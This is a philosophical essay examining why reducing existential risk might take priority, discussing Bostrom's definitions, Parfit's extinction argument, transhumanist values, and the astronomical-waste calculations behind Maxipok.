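# Normative grounds for prioritising existential risk reduction

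## Existential risk and the early arguments about human extinction

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of some other event that would permanently and drastically reduce what humanity could achieve. The usual examples are nuclear war, engineered viruses, badly designed artificial intelligence and large asteroids. The people who study these risks disagree about how likely they are and, more fundamentally, about why reducing them should take priority over other good work, such as curing disease or ending poverty. Some point to the huge number of people who could live in the centuries to come. Others appeal to duties towards past and future generations, or to the wish of people alive today to stay alive. These reasons differ in strength, and some apply to extinction but not to other existential catastrophes.

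During the Cold War, the moral argument was mostly about nuclear weapons. The philosopher Jeff McMahan (1986) looked back on an "old debate" about whether it would be better to be "red" or dead, meaning to live under Soviet domination or to die in a nuclear war. He objected that no real policy choice was ever so stark. Hans Jonas and Jonathan Schell had already argued that people have a duty not to gamble with humanity's existence. The term "existential risk" came later, along with a broader idea of what could be lost.

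### What the term covers

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He sorted risks by how many people they threaten and how badly those people would fare. A stolen car is a personal, endurable loss. Genocide is local but terminal for the people it destroys. Existential risks are both global and terminal, because they threaten all of humankind and its successors with a loss from which there is no recovery. The classification depends heavily on permanence. A Nazi-style empire that ruled the world for a decade would count as "endurable", though Bostrom did not mean the word as a comment on how bad it would be. In *Calamity Theory*, a book critical of the field, the chapter *Endgame Philosophy* objects that this classification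 sets the bar "incredibly and unnecessarily high" and pushes historical violence on a planetary scale into a lesser class.

Whether an event counts as an existential risk depends on the evidence available at the time. Before the first atomic test in 1945, some of the bomb's builders worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. This was impossible, but nobody knew that for certain, so Bostrom counts the test as the first man-made existential risk.

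Bostrom's later and more widely read paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), kept extinction in the definition but required that it be premature, and reworded the rest as "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Requiring prematurity excludes an extinction that physics forces on a civilisation after it has done most of what it could. In *The precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord shortened the definition to "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". As Greaves explains in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), Ord did not need to list extinction separately because an extinct humanity has no potential left. By "humanity" Ord means roughly what Bostrom's two definitions call "Earth-originating intelligent life", so under all three definitions it would not in itself be a catastrophe if our descendants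 evolved into another species.

Ord distinguishes three forms that the loss can take: extinction, unrecovered collapse and permanent dystopia. A laboratory virus that spreads for months before it kills might cause extinction. A nuclear war might cause an unrecovered collapse by reducing the survivors to subsistence farming, and their descendants might never rebuild because earlier generations had already burned the most accessible coal and oil. In a permanent dystopia, a world government with surveillance good enough to defeat every revolt might keep nearly everyone in misery for as long as the species lasts, although civilisation would survive and the population might even grow.

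Putting the surveillance state on this list requires some opinion about what makes a future good. Bostrom conceded the same point in 2002 about advanced civilisations that achieve only a small part of what was possible, since recognising one requires knowing what is desirable. In his example, if a desirable future is one that contains as many as possible of the people now alive, then a smooth, peaceful transition to a far more advanced civilisation eighty years from now would count as an existential catastrophe, because almost all of those people would have died before it came, barring a breakthrough in life extension. Bostrom did not try to settle whether "desirable" should have that meaning.

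By 2013 Bostrom described the concept as "in part an evaluative notion", but he thought purely descriptive criteria were enough for two of his classes, extinction and permanent stagnation. In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches "technological maturity", roughly the greatest control over nature that is feasible. These criteria are descriptive, but calling an outcome that meets them a catastrophe still requires a value judgement. A contented society whose technology levelled off a little above today's, and stayed there for a million centuries, would meet the criterion for stagnation. Calling that a catastrophe assumes that the opportunities it missed were worth having. Bostrom argues that they would be, because mature technology could support astronomical numbers of long and fulfilling lives.

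Greaves rejects one candidate for a value-free meaning of "potential", the best future that remains possible. She gives the case of a global dictatorship that has a 1% chance of being overthrown. The best possible future is as good as it was before the takeover, since the dictatorship might still fall, but almost everything worth hoping for has become very unlikely. She concludes that potential should be understood as expected value, so that an existential catastrophe is an event that removes a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future. She suggests that 50% and 90% would both be reasonable thresholds. On that reading, one needs a whole scale of value to identify an existential catastrophe.

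Bostrom's definition of existential risk leaves open even whether extinction is bad. In 2002 he wrote that if it really were better not to exist, the end of the species should not count as an existential disaster. In 2013 he instead counted every premature extinction, but denied that badness is part of the definition. Either way, the case for preventing extinction has to come from outside the definition.

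### What "priority" can mean

People who call existential risk a priority may be making any of three claims. The neglect claim, which is the weakest, is that reducing existential risk deserves more effort than it now gets. The ranking claim is that it deserves more effort than any other single cause. The dominance claim is that it outweighs all other causes put together.

These claims have very different implications for a budget. Suppose a government spends 1 unit in every 1,000 on reducing existential risk. If it ought to spend 2, the neglect claim is true. The ranking claim is true only if existential risk ought to be the largest item, which might mean 200 units where health gets 150. If the dominance claim is true, the government should be ready to strip funding from health, schools and everything else whenever that would buy a real reduction in the risk.

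Evidence for one claim may do little to support the others. The neglect claim requires only that the next unit of money or effort would do more good reducing existential risk than it would elsewhere, and someone with no opinion about the distant future could accept that. The dominance claim requires an enormous value on one side of the comparison and a moral theory on which a large enough value always outweighs everything else.

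Bostrom stated the priority of reducing existential risk in stronger and weaker forms. In a 2013 paper he compared the number of academic papers on existential risk with the number on less important subjects and found the neglect striking. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Existential risk prevention as the most important task for humanity* (2011), which ranks prevention above all other tasks. The published text also calls reducing existential risk a "dominant" consideration, but only when people act out of impersonal concern for humankind as a whole. He proposed Maxipok, his rule of maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, for people acting from that concern. His claim was weaker for moral theories that do not add up value across lives, where he said only that reducing existential risk is "very important".

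### Whose lives count

Much of that variation stems from a single disagreement, which a small calculation can illustrate. The usual way to compare acts with uncertain results is by expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose that a programme lowers the chance of human extinction this century by 0.1 percentage points, from 10% to 9.9%, and that each life counts for one unit of value.

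If we count only the 8 billion people alive today, the programme saves an expected 0.001 × 8 billion, or 8 million, lives. Its expected value is the same as that of a programme certain to save 8 million people.

The figure is much larger if it includes people who could live later. Bostrom assumes that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support at least a billion people at a time. That makes 10¹⁸ years of human life, or about 10¹⁶ lives of normal length. If humanity lasts the full billion years once it is past the present danger, the same cut in risk is worth 0.001 × 10¹⁶, or 10 trillion, lives. This is more than a million times the earlier figure, and the increase comes entirely from counting future people, since the programme and the probabilities are the same.

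On the total view, the larger figure is the right one, because an outcome is better the more total well-being it contains, regardless of who has it or when they live. A happy life that never begins therefore reduces the total as much as the loss of an equally happy life that somebody would have led anyway. A well-known objection to this view is that, for any population of ten billion people with excellent lives, it implies that some vastly larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. Parfit (1984) named this the Repugnant Conclusion in *Reasons and Persons* and spent much of the book's last part looking for a theory that avoids it.

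The total view is one of several impersonal views, which also count the value of lives that may or may not come into existence. Impersonal views do not necessarily favour survival. If the value of an outcome depends on the average quality of all lives ever lived, additional people improve it only if their lives are better than the average so far. Parfit thought this absurd, partly because research on the well-being of the ancient Egyptians would then be relevant to whether a couple today should have a child.

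On a person-affecting view, an act is better or worse only through its effects on particular people, in most versions those who exist or will exist regardless of the act. In his last paper, *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, Parfit (2017) tested the strictest form of this view. He imagined that everyone could live for a thousand years, but only by becoming unable to have children, and that everyone chose to do so. Human history would end when they died. What he called the narrow principles hold that an outcome cannot be worse, nor an act wrong, if it is worse for nobody. These principles imply that this extinction would not be a worse outcome and that choosing it would not be wrong.

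Parfit believed that these principles were deeply mistaken, though not obviously so, and his main objection does not depend on extinction. Suppose a woman, Clare, can conceive a child now who will die of a disease at forty, or wait two months and conceive a different child who will live to eighty. Most people think that she should wait. But if she doesn't, her child has no complaint, because that child's life is worth living and the alternative was never to have existed. The same holds for the victims of a cheap energy policy that causes lethal floods and heatwaves in later centuries. They would not have existed without the policy, because it changed who met whom and when they had children. Anyone who thinks that Clare makes things worse by not waiting, or that the energy planners make things worse by choosing this policy, must give up the narrow principles.

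Two alternatives to strict person-affecting views keep some of their spirit. Parfit came to favour a "wide" person-affecting principle, on which bringing someone into existence with a good life can benefit that person, so preventing billions of good lives is again a loss. The other alternative gives possible people some weight, but less than people who will exist in any case. With numbers as large as Bostrom's, a moderate discount makes little practical difference. If each possible life had a thousandth of the weight of a present one, the cut in risk would still be worth the equivalent of 10 billion present lives for its effect on future people, against 8 million for its effect on people alive now. Present lives would count for more in total only if the weight fell below one millionth.

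### Peace, 99% and 100%

The best-known argument about extinction predates the term "existential risk" by eighteen years. At the end of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He assumed that each is worse than the one before, and expected most people to see the greater difference between peace and 99% killed. An experiment reported by the British Psychological Society, which used 80% instead of 99%, supports that prediction. Parfit himself believed that the difference between 99% and 100% is "very much greater", because civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth will be habitable for at least a billion more, so extinction would prevent nearly all of civilisation's possible history.

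With today's population, a war that kills 99% of people would cause 7.92 billion deaths. Killing everyone would add 80 million deaths, plus the loss of everyone who would have lived afterwards. If only deaths count, the step from peace to 99% is 99 times as large as the step from 99% to 100%. If lives that never begin count equally, the second step is larger once the future would have held more than about 7.84 billion lives, which is less than one more generation at the present population size. A future of a billion years is needed to show that the second step is "very much greater", but a far shorter one is enough to show that it is greater.

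Parfit's claim that the step from a war killing 99% of people to one killing everyone is worse than the step from peace to the 99% war depends on the surviving 1% being able to rebuild. Let *p* be the probability that they do and *F* the number of future lives at stake, and suppose that a future without recovery is worth nothing. With a population of 8 billion, the first step from peace then loses 7.92 billion lives plus an expected (1 − *p*)*F* future lives, and the final step loses 80 million plus *pF*. For a very large *F*, the final step is worse only if recovery is more likely than not, and at *p* = 0.9 it is about nine times as bad. If recovery were impossible, the 99% war would itself be an existential catastrophe, and the last deaths would add comparatively little. In 2013 Bostrom expected that civilisation would eventually be rebuilt, though in 2002 he had raised the worry that exhausted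 fuels and ores might prevent this.

The other premises are that humanity's future would be good on balance and that losing it would make the outcome worse. Parfit pointed out that two very different groups would accept them. Classical utilitarians, such as the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, would regard the destruction of mankind as by far the greatest conceivable crime because of the happiness it would prevent. The second group sees little value in a mere sum of happiness. They care about what Sidgwick called "ideal goods" (the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world community) and expect the highest achievements to lie ahead. Parfit's example of a field with such potential was non-religious ethics, which very few people had made their life's work before about 1960. Because this second group could also accept the premises, his conclusion does not require the total view.

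The argument requires that something good which never comes about can be a loss even when nobody is left to suffer it. Narrow person-affecting theorists reject this premise. They can accept the claims about the billion years, the recovery and the happiness of future people, and still hold that the only loss in the final step is 80 million deaths. They can also reject the appeal to ideal goods, unless someone now alive has a stake in whether the arts and sciences continue.

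Other critics include the pessimists in Parfit's 2017 paper, who think that most lives contain so much suffering that the future would not be good. Greaves mentions writers who think that humans do so much harm to other animals that early extinction would be an improvement. The most radical position is antinatalism, which Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, defines as the view that extinction is better than survival even if the additional people would be happy and would not make anyone else's life worse.

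Anyone who offers a ground for putting existential risk first must say whether it counts against extinction itself or only against the killing. Parfit's thousand-year lives separate the two, since in that case humanity ends without a single early death. The proponent must also say whether the ground is strong enough to support the neglect claim, the ranking claim or dominance, and whether it also applies to collapse and permanent tyranny. A ground may apply to some of these outcomes and not others. Greaves observes that people who doubt whether extinction would be very bad are still likely to want a word for catastrophes such as a permanent totalitarian takeover. The narrow principles, however, offer limited help in explaining what is wrong with such a takeover. A world tyranny would change who is born, just as the energy policy would, and after a few generations its subjects would be people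 who would never have existed in a free world. If their lives were just worth living, the tyranny would have been worse for none of them.

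## The transhumanist case for security (from 1998)

Transhumanists can explain why a permanent halt to human development would be a loss even if nobody died. Transhumanism is the view that people should be free to use technology to go far beyond present human limits of lifespan, intellect and feeling. Those who went far enough would become posthumans, beings descended from or made by humans, with capacities greatly exceeding those of anyone alive today. If becoming posthuman is among the best things that could happen to us, then extinction, lasting collapse and permanent tyranny would be terrible partly because they would prevent it. The early transhumanists, though, wrote far more about the opportunity to become posthuman than about how humanity might lose it.

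### From the Extropians to the Declaration

Bostrom (2005) writes in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* that the wish for new capacities is as old as the species, but the organised movement is recent. Gleiberman (2023), in the critical working paper *Effective Altruism*, traces it to the Extropians, a libertarian subculture that formed around Max More in the 1980s. More's *The Extropian Principles* (1996) set out five ideals: boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order. More had little patience with predictions of disaster. He opposed an environmentalism that "hallucinates catastrophe", and thought that market prices made any restraint on growth unnecessary. He favoured "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies", but in the same sentence refused to "stifle evolutionary advancement".

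More wanted people to judge the risks of self-experimentation and take responsibility for the outcome, without the state deciding for them what was safe. That is a reasonable policy for someone who tries an untested memory drug, because the person who takes the risk also bears most of the harm. It does not help with an engineered virus, which would harm people who never agreed to the experiment, and More's principles offer little else for such dangers beyond the advice to be careful.

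In March 1998 Bostrom, then at the London School of Economics, posted a draft of *Transhumanist Principles 2.1* to a mailing list. Its fifth point described two possible tragedies without ranking them: technophobia and needless prohibitions might prevent the enormous benefits of new technology, or intelligent life might go extinct in "some disaster or war involving advanced technologies". The people who commented on the draft included More, so the warning about extinction did not come from a camp that had broken with the Extropians.

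Twelve days later, in a post headed *Transhumanist Declaration*, Bostrom (1998) announced the text "that will have to do for now". He also changed his one-sentence definition of transhumanism. He had previously said that we "can and should" use technology to overcome our biological limits. In the new version, he first predicted that technology will dramatically transform the human condition, then added that using rational methods to overcome those limits is a good thing. If the transformation is coming anyway, even people who never wanted it have a pressing reason to care whether it goes well.

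Bostrom's essay *What is Transhumanism?* (1998) listed extinction alongside superintelligent machines, lifelong emotional well-being and vastly longer lives as prospects. His main example of the danger was molecular nanotechnology, the hypothetical building of machines atom by atom. A terrorist group might obtain it before anyone had developed adequate defences, and he thought it possible that none exist. He still praised what More called "dynamic optimism", which he took to mean that hard effort and smart choices can achieve good results. In a 2001 postscript he wrote that he now paid more attention to obstacles and downsides, and he called planning to minimise the risks "a central concern".

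More and Bostrom both co-wrote *The Transhumanist Declaration* (1998) with Baily, Sandberg and colleagues. Later authors revised it, and the version that the board of the transhumanist organisation Humanity+ adopted in March 2009 calls for heavy funding for four urgent priorities: reducing existential risks, preserving life and health, relieving grave suffering, and improving human foresight and wisdom. This is a version of the neglect claim, that existential risk deserves more effort than it gets, but it doesn't amount to the ranking claim because the same sentence includes the three other priorities.

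Gleiberman interprets the change of emphasis as a strategy for becoming respectable. Early transhumanists had a reputation for radical libertarianism and unbridled optimism, and in 2002 James Hughes, another transhumanist, advised them to drop their "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots" and commit themselves to safety and fairness. Gleiberman calls the result "inoculation", in which a movement admits the dangers of its project in advance to protect the project from attack. The dates are inconclusive, because Bostrom was writing about extinction four years before Hughes gave this advice, but by Gleiberman's account the Extropian image was already a liability in the late 1990s. Gleiberman also finds it telling that the people who warned about these technologies wanted to build them. But wanting both safety and progress is not evidence of bad faith if there is a sound argument for it, and Bostrom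 soon offered one.

### The argument of *Transhumanist Values*

The fullest statement of the case is by Bostrom (2003), in *Transhumanist Values*, which a second journal reprinted in 2005. In outline, the argument runs:

1. Some ways of living that lie beyond present human capacities may be extremely valuable.
2. These may already be values for us, although we cannot yet appreciate them.
3. We therefore have reason to want the opportunity to explore posthuman life, which Bostrom calls the core transhumanist value.
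4. Realising that value requires global security, technological progress and wide access to the technology.
5. An existential catastrophe would end the exploration for good, so we must avoid one.

Bostrom supports the first step with an analogy. Chimpanzees lack the mental capacity to understand human philosophy or the subtleties of human relationships, and humans may be similarly unable to understand posthuman life. He adds that we die too early to find out what we might become. If Beethoven and Goethe had stayed healthy until now, they might have reached a maturity that we can barely imagine, though Bostrom admits that they might instead have become "rigid old grumps". He claims only that there is a serious possibility of something very precious outside the human range, and that this is a reason to explore it.

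The possibility of valuable posthuman ways of living is enough to justify exploring them, provided that exploring is not too dangerous. The unexplored range presumably also contains terrible ways of living, and if we cannot grasp the good ones, we may be no better at recognising the bad ones in advance. Bostrom's recommendation of "careful, incremental exploration" is a sensible response. A harder problem is that people who cannot comprehend posthuman values can't judge how great those values are, or how much present good they should give up for a chance at them. This step therefore gives a reason to protect the opportunity but doesn't establish how strong that reason is.

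### Values we do not yet want

In the second step, Bostrom answers the suspicion that transhumanists would give up human values for alien ones, using a theory of value from the philosopher David Lewis. As Bostrom states the theory, something is one of your values exactly when you would want to want it if you were perfectly acquainted with it and thinking as clearly as possible. Wanting something is not enough, since a smoker who is trying to quit wants a cigarette but does not want to want it. If chamber music bores a man, but hearing it as a trained musician does would make him want to want more of it, then on this theory chamber music is already one of his values.

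Bostrom thinks there may be posthuman goods that we don't want, and may not even want to want, because we lack the faculties to become acquainted with them. We would want them if we had those faculties and thought clearly. On this account, favouring human beings means helping them realise their own ideals, some of which may be out of reach of a human body and brain. An existential catastrophe would then be a loss by our own standards. This argument doesn't depend on adding up the happiness of unborn people, so someone who rejects the total view can accept it.

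The theory shows only that posthuman goods could be values for us. Whether they are depends on what we would want if we were perfectly acquainted with posthuman life, which might require a posthuman brain. But changing a brain that much could create the desire rather than reveal it. A thorough enough change could make someone want to want almost anything, including servitude, and few people would conclude that servitude had been a value for them all along. To rule out such cases, a defender has to distinguish changes that improve someone's view of a thing from changes that replace the person judging it.

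Bostrom also considers the worry that a radically enhanced being might no longer be the same person. He compares it to the theological puzzle about souls that lose many of their bodily attributes before entering heaven. He answers that adding capacities threatens identity less than removing them does. An education can transform someone's intellectual life without ending that person, and extra memory or health might do the same. This is plausible for moderate enhancements but less reassuring for larger ones, and the values that most exceed our comprehension are likely to require the largest changes. Bostrom adds that, whether or not identity is preserved, we may prefer future people to be posthuman if their lives would be more worthwhile. This means comparing the lives of different possible people, which strict person-affecting theorists reject.

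It is also unclear whom "us" refers to, because Lewis's theory, in Bostrom's wording, defines what is a value "for you". Two people might become perfectly acquainted with the same posthuman life, think equally clearly, and still disagree about whether they want to want it.

### Højme's objection

Højme (2019), in *Whose Survival?*, attacks the idea that humanity has general values. He draws on *Dialectic of Enlightenment* (1944), in which Theodor Adorno and Max Horkheimer argued that the Enlightenment became the kind of myth it had set out to destroy. In their account, its thinkers dispelled the old myths by appealing to universal categories, such as human rights, but then treated these categories as absolute and tolerated nothing outside them. Højme thinks Bostrom does the same with "Earth-originating intelligent life" and the values he supposes it to share. On this view, individual people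 do not fit such concepts completely, and those who do not fit are overlooked.

Højme takes his evidence about values mostly from *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's 2014 book on machines that outthink humans. Bostrom argued that most philosophers must be wrong about ethics, since no ethical theory commands majority support, and he suggested leaving part of the work of choosing values to the machine, with humans reviewing the result. Højme objects that the reviewers would disagree about values just as people do now. This is a real difficulty for that proposal, but *Transhumanist Values* differs because its core value is an opportunity, which people can want for different reasons. Bostrom expects some people to develop in different directions and others to stay as they are. He objects to anyone imposing a single standard, and cites eugenics and Soviet totalitarianism as warnings.

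The best transhumanist reply is that the case for security doesn't require people to agree on a list of human values. People with incompatible ideals nearly all need a surviving world in which to pursue them. That includes Højme, who ends by quoting Adorno's picture of utopia as "a togetherness of diversity", which extinction would also make impossible.

I find no equally good reply in the case of stagnation. If enhancement never arrives, a member of a religious community that wants to live as its ancestors did loses nothing by her own standards. To call this a catastrophe for her, a transhumanist must claim to know what she would want to want after an experience nobody has had, so Højme's complaint about unfounded general values is justified here.

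He also complains that concern for humanity in general neglects actual lives. He takes the notion of grievability from Judith Butler: a life is ungrievable if the person has no assurance of food or shelter and no institution would help them if they fell into hardship. He imagines an asteroid due to strike in six months, with a few spacecraft as the only means of escape. Humanity would survive even though most people would die, and he argues that the rich, powerful and well connected would probably get the seats, as they would have got the shelters in a nuclear war.

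Bostrom's condition of wide access is meant to rule out such an attitude, and his reasons for it include fairness, solidarity and the relief of suffering. Some Extropians did hold the attitude. The essay *The Extropian Creed* reports that the roboticist Hans Moravec told an interviewer in 1993 that humans would be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket". Bostrom insists that "Human beings are not disposable", but he calls access for a tiny elite merely "sub-optimal", while he treats security as nonnegotiable. Højme's spacecraft would therefore satisfy the security condition but fail the condition of wide access, which Bostrom describes as an ideal. Unfair boarding is a reason to change who gets the seats rather than to cancel the launch, but Højme is right that survival by itself gives most people nothing.

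He is less persuasive on the numbers. He reads Parfit as saying that extinction is infinitely worse than the death of nearly everyone, a far stronger claim than Parfit made, and *Transhumanist Values* does not use Parfit's comparison anyway. Another objection is that too few people share transhumanist ideals for them to guide everyone's priorities, which could be true even if the argument were sound.

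### Security as a means

Bostrom includes the security condition because the core value, exploring posthuman life, will never be realised if we go extinct or permanently destroy our potential to develop. Security is a means to that value, so this argument gives people who do not care about exploring posthuman life no reason to want it, though they may have excellent other reasons to prevent a nuclear war. For those who do accept the core value, the reason is only as strong as their attachment to it.

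Something can also be indispensable without being a priority. Every human project needs oxygen, but no charity needs to supply it to the general public, because there is plenty. To get from "security is fundamental" to "we should work on security", Bostrom needs a premise about how much danger there is. He cites several recent discussions, including his own 2002 paper, that put the combined probability of existential risks at a very substantial level. If the true figure were one in a million per century, a transhumanist could accept every step about values and still spend the money on research into ageing. Bostrom recommends international peace and cooperation, strong action against the spread of weapons of mass destruction, surveillance technology that can detect illicit weapons programmes, and more study of the risks.

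The core value also determines which outcomes count as catastrophes. In 2002 Bostrom divided existential catastrophes into four classes and defined three of them in terms of posthumanity. A "bang" is a sudden extinction. In a "crunch", human life continues but humanity permanently loses the ability to become posthuman. In a "shriek", some form of posthumanity arrives but realises only a narrow band of what is possible and desirable. In a "whimper", a posthuman civilisation gradually loses the things we value.

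Many people would not regard a crunch as a catastrophe. If a treaty banned radical enhancement for ever and, by closing the laboratories, also removed most of the danger from engineered viruses, someone who thinks that ordinary human life is good enough, or that altering it would be wrong, would call this a triumph. Judged by the core value alone, the treaty would be a permanent failure, however long and contented the lives that followed, and no better than extinction, since nobody would get to explore posthuman life in either case. Bostrom would certainly distinguish the two, because his list of transhumanist values also includes saving lives and the well-being of all sentient beings. But extinction is then worse than stagnation because of these other values, which people who have never heard of transhumanism also hold.

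### Speed and the 150,000 deaths a day

In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom calls global security the "most fundamental and nonnegotiable requirement" of the transhumanist project and says that we must avoid existential catastrophe "at any cost". He also points out that 150,000 people die every day without access to the technologies that could have made them posthuman. Fewer people will miss out if the technology arrives sooner, so wide access is, "other things being equal", an argument for moving forward as quickly as possible.

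Other things are often not equal. Suppose that a year of extra safety testing would delay enhancement technology by a year and lower the chance of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points. At 150,000 deaths a day, about 55 million people would die during the delay. With 6 billion people alive, the figure Bostrom used, the lower risk would save an expected 6 million of them. If only people now alive count, and if dying without access is as bad for them as dying in a catastrophe, the expected loss from the delay is about nine times the gain. If nothing may be traded against security, the testing should go ahead even if it lowered the risk by only one in a billion. Later writers have built much more careful models of how much risk life extension would justify.

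That absolute ranking is the literal meaning of "at any cost". It would also explain the phrase "other things being equal", because speed would then decide only between equally safe options. The ranking would justify waiting centuries for enhancement technology as long as the wait kept lowering the total risk, even slightly. Everyone now alive would then die without access, although Bostrom wants the benefits to come "preferably within our lifetime". The ranking would not forbid the technology for ever, since giving it up permanently would itself be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition.

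Another possible ranking requires society to bring existential risk below some threshold, after which it may move as fast as it can. Bostrom comes close to this when he says that the exploration must not impose "unacceptable existential risks", which suggests that some risks are acceptable. I think this is the more charitable reading, because it lets both the security requirement and the daily deaths influence policy. But he doesn't name a threshold or say how to find one. A third approach would weigh safety against delay case by case, but this would need a rate of exchange between them, which he also doesn't give. His summary table lists the three conditions, with security at the top.

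The core value cannot supply the missing ranking, because it supports both sides. Bostrom says that its full realisation requires that, ideally, everybody should have the opportunity to explore posthuman life. If it were enough for someone to do so someday, security would easily come first, since a century's delay would matter little as long as the exploration eventually took place. He imagines someone painlessly killing all six billion people and replacing them with six billion similar ones, and says that we ought to resist this strongly. By analogy, he argues, as many existing humans as possible should get the chance to become posthuman, and a new set of posthumans would not be an adequate substitute. People who die during the testing therefore suffer a loss that later posthumans cannot make up for.

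Bostrom did rank safety above speed in a separate 2003 paper, *Astronomical Waste*. Gleiberman quotes him as telling "standard utilitarians" that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four". He based that ranking on the enormous number of people who could live in the future. *Transhumanist Values* does not depend on that number.

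## Total utilitarianism and the rule of avoiding catastrophe first (from 2003)

In *Astronomical Waste* (*Utilitas*, 2003), Bostrom used the total view to derive the trade-off between safety and speed that he left out of *Transhumanist Values*. He concluded that a utilitarian should accept millions of years of delay to reduce existential risk by one percentage point. The same priority lies behind Maxipok, a rule of thumb that he introduced in 2002 and developed in 2013, under which altruists should make an existential catastrophe as unlikely as they can. Some of the rule's critics share his concern for the distant future but think that people can also improve it in ways other than avoiding catastrophe.

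### The cost of a second's delay

Bostrom begins by noting that stars radiate energy into empty space, where it is lost permanently, and that an advanced civilisation could have used this energy to support people with worthwhile lives. He estimates how many people for the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes our own and contains about 10¹³ stars. With nanotechnology that engineers have outlined but not built, the resources around one star might run a computer performing 10⁴² operations per second. He assumes a human brain performs about 10¹⁷ operations per second, so one star could support 10²⁵ simulated human minds and the whole supercluster 10³⁸. If each of them lives for a century, delaying settlement of the supercluster by a century prevents 10³⁸ lives, or about 10²⁹ per second.

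Readers who doubt that a simulation could be a person can use Bostrom's more cautious estimate, which allows for about 10¹⁰ biological humans around an average star. That makes 10²³ people at a time, and each second of delay still prevents more than ten trillion lives. Bostrom claims only that the true figure is huge, not that either estimate is accurate.

Given these numbers, it seems that a utilitarian should try to speed up settlement. Bringing it forward by one second would do more good than almost any other charitable project, if the additional lives were worth living. Bostrom adds that people who are not utilitarians, or who value more than happiness, can also regard the loss from delay as enormous. Someone who values friendship, noble character or the appreciation of beauty will reach the same conclusion if they think that a person's flourishing counts for no less when many others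 are flourishing too or when it happens later.

### Why safety comes before speed

Humanity could also lose these lives by never settling space. Suppose a settled civilisation would last *T* years and produce value *v* in each. A delay of *d* years then loses *dv*, and lowering the risk of never settling space by *r* gains *rTv*. The two are equal when *d* = *rT*. If *T* is a billion years and *r* is one percentage point, *d* is 10 million years. Bostrom writes "over 10 million" because galaxies last for several billion years.

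The value per year, *v*, cancels out of this calculation because the population multiplies both sides equally. Safety therefore ranks above speed whether the supercluster could hold 10³⁸ people or only a few billion. The ranking depends on how long the future could last compared with the delays that people can realistically cause or prevent, which are years or decades. The enormous populations instead make both safety and speed look far more important than curing diseases or relieving poverty.

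In the earlier example of the enhancement technology, a year of extra testing lowered the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. If only people now alive counted, the deaths during that year outweighed the gain by about nine to one. On the total view, with a billion years at stake, the same cut in risk would justify a million years of testing. Bostrom goes further and writes that even the slightest effect on the probability of settlement outweighs any effect on its date. Taken literally, that is too strong, because on his own assumptions a year's delay that lowered the risk by less than one in a billion would lose more value than it gained.

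The ranking also depends on how one values benefits that arrive later. Bostrom thinks the loss would remain enormous even with some discounting of the future, and with populations this large he is probably right. But discounting affects the choice between safety and speed much more. At a constant rate of 1% a year, delaying settlement by one year reduces the discounted value of everything that follows by about 1%, roughly the same reduction as one percentage point of extra risk would cause, so the break-even delay falls from ten million years to about one. The argument for extreme patience therefore works only if well-being should not be discounted merely because it comes later, as most utilitarians believe.

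In the paper's title, "astronomical waste" strictly refers to the value lost through delay. Many later writers instead use the phrase for the value lost through extinction, according to the Effective Altruism Forum entry *Astronomical waste*, and some prefer "astronomical stakes" for that larger loss.

### What the 2003 paper offers people alive today

Bostrom also asked what a utilitarian who holds a person-affecting view should do. His answer depends on whether anyone now alive will live to see space settled. If nobody will, sudden extinction would cut an average of about 40 years from each of six billion lives, or 240 billion years of life in total. Bostrom placed this loss in the same "big ballpark" as those from poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing extinction would be very important but would not dominate everything else. Such a utilitarian would have to work out where their own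 effort could do the most good.

He thought it overconfident, though, to put the chance of present people surviving that long below 1%, because medicine might learn to stop and reverse ageing, and technological forecasts have a poor record. How much a 1% chance matters depends on how much a person could gain from astronomical resources. Bill Gates does not seem much better off than many people of modest means, which suggests that additional wealth soon stops helping. But if future technology could turn wealth into longer life and greater mental powers, there might be no such limit. A 1% chance of living for a billion years would then be worth ten million years in expectation, compared with the 40 years that a person without that chance would lose to extinction.

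On those assumptions, a person-affecting utilitarian has a far stronger reason to prevent extinction, but also a reason to hurry. By her standards, humanity's survival does no good if everyone now alive dies of old age before the benefits arrive. Bostrom concluded that she should emphasise speed and balance the danger of ageing against that of catastrophe, whereas a total utilitarian should choose safety over speed whenever they conflict. His argument therefore supports the dominance claim, that existential risk outweighs all other causes combined, only for people who count lives that may never begin.

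### A hundred million lives and Maxipok

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom compared a tiny cut in existential risk with saving lives now. He used his most cautious estimate of the future, 10¹⁶ lives, which assumes another billion years on Earth without space settlement or simulated minds. On that estimate, lowering existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, has an expected gain of 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives, or 100 million.

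By this arithmetic, a civil servant whose career had a one in a hundred million chance of preventing otherwise certain extinction would have done as much good as someone who definitely saved a hundred million people. No one could measure a change in risk that small. The figure also depends on humanity then lasting a billion years, which later critics dispute. If simulated minds spread through space are included, Bostrom's estimate of future lives rises to 10⁵², and the same cut in risk is worth 10⁴⁴ lives. A person who accepts such numbers can hardly justify working on anything that has no bearing on existential risk.

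Maxipok is short for "maximise the probability of an OK outcome", where an OK outcome is any outcome without existential catastrophe. Bostrom called the rule "at best" a rule of thumb or prima facie suggestion, not a principle that always holds, because there are other moral aims besides preventing existential catastrophe. He also distinguished it from the better-known rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. Some existential risk will remain whatever we do, so the worst case is always extinction. Following the best-worst-case rule would therefore mean making the most of the time left, which Bostrom illustrated with everyone partying as if there were no tomorrow.

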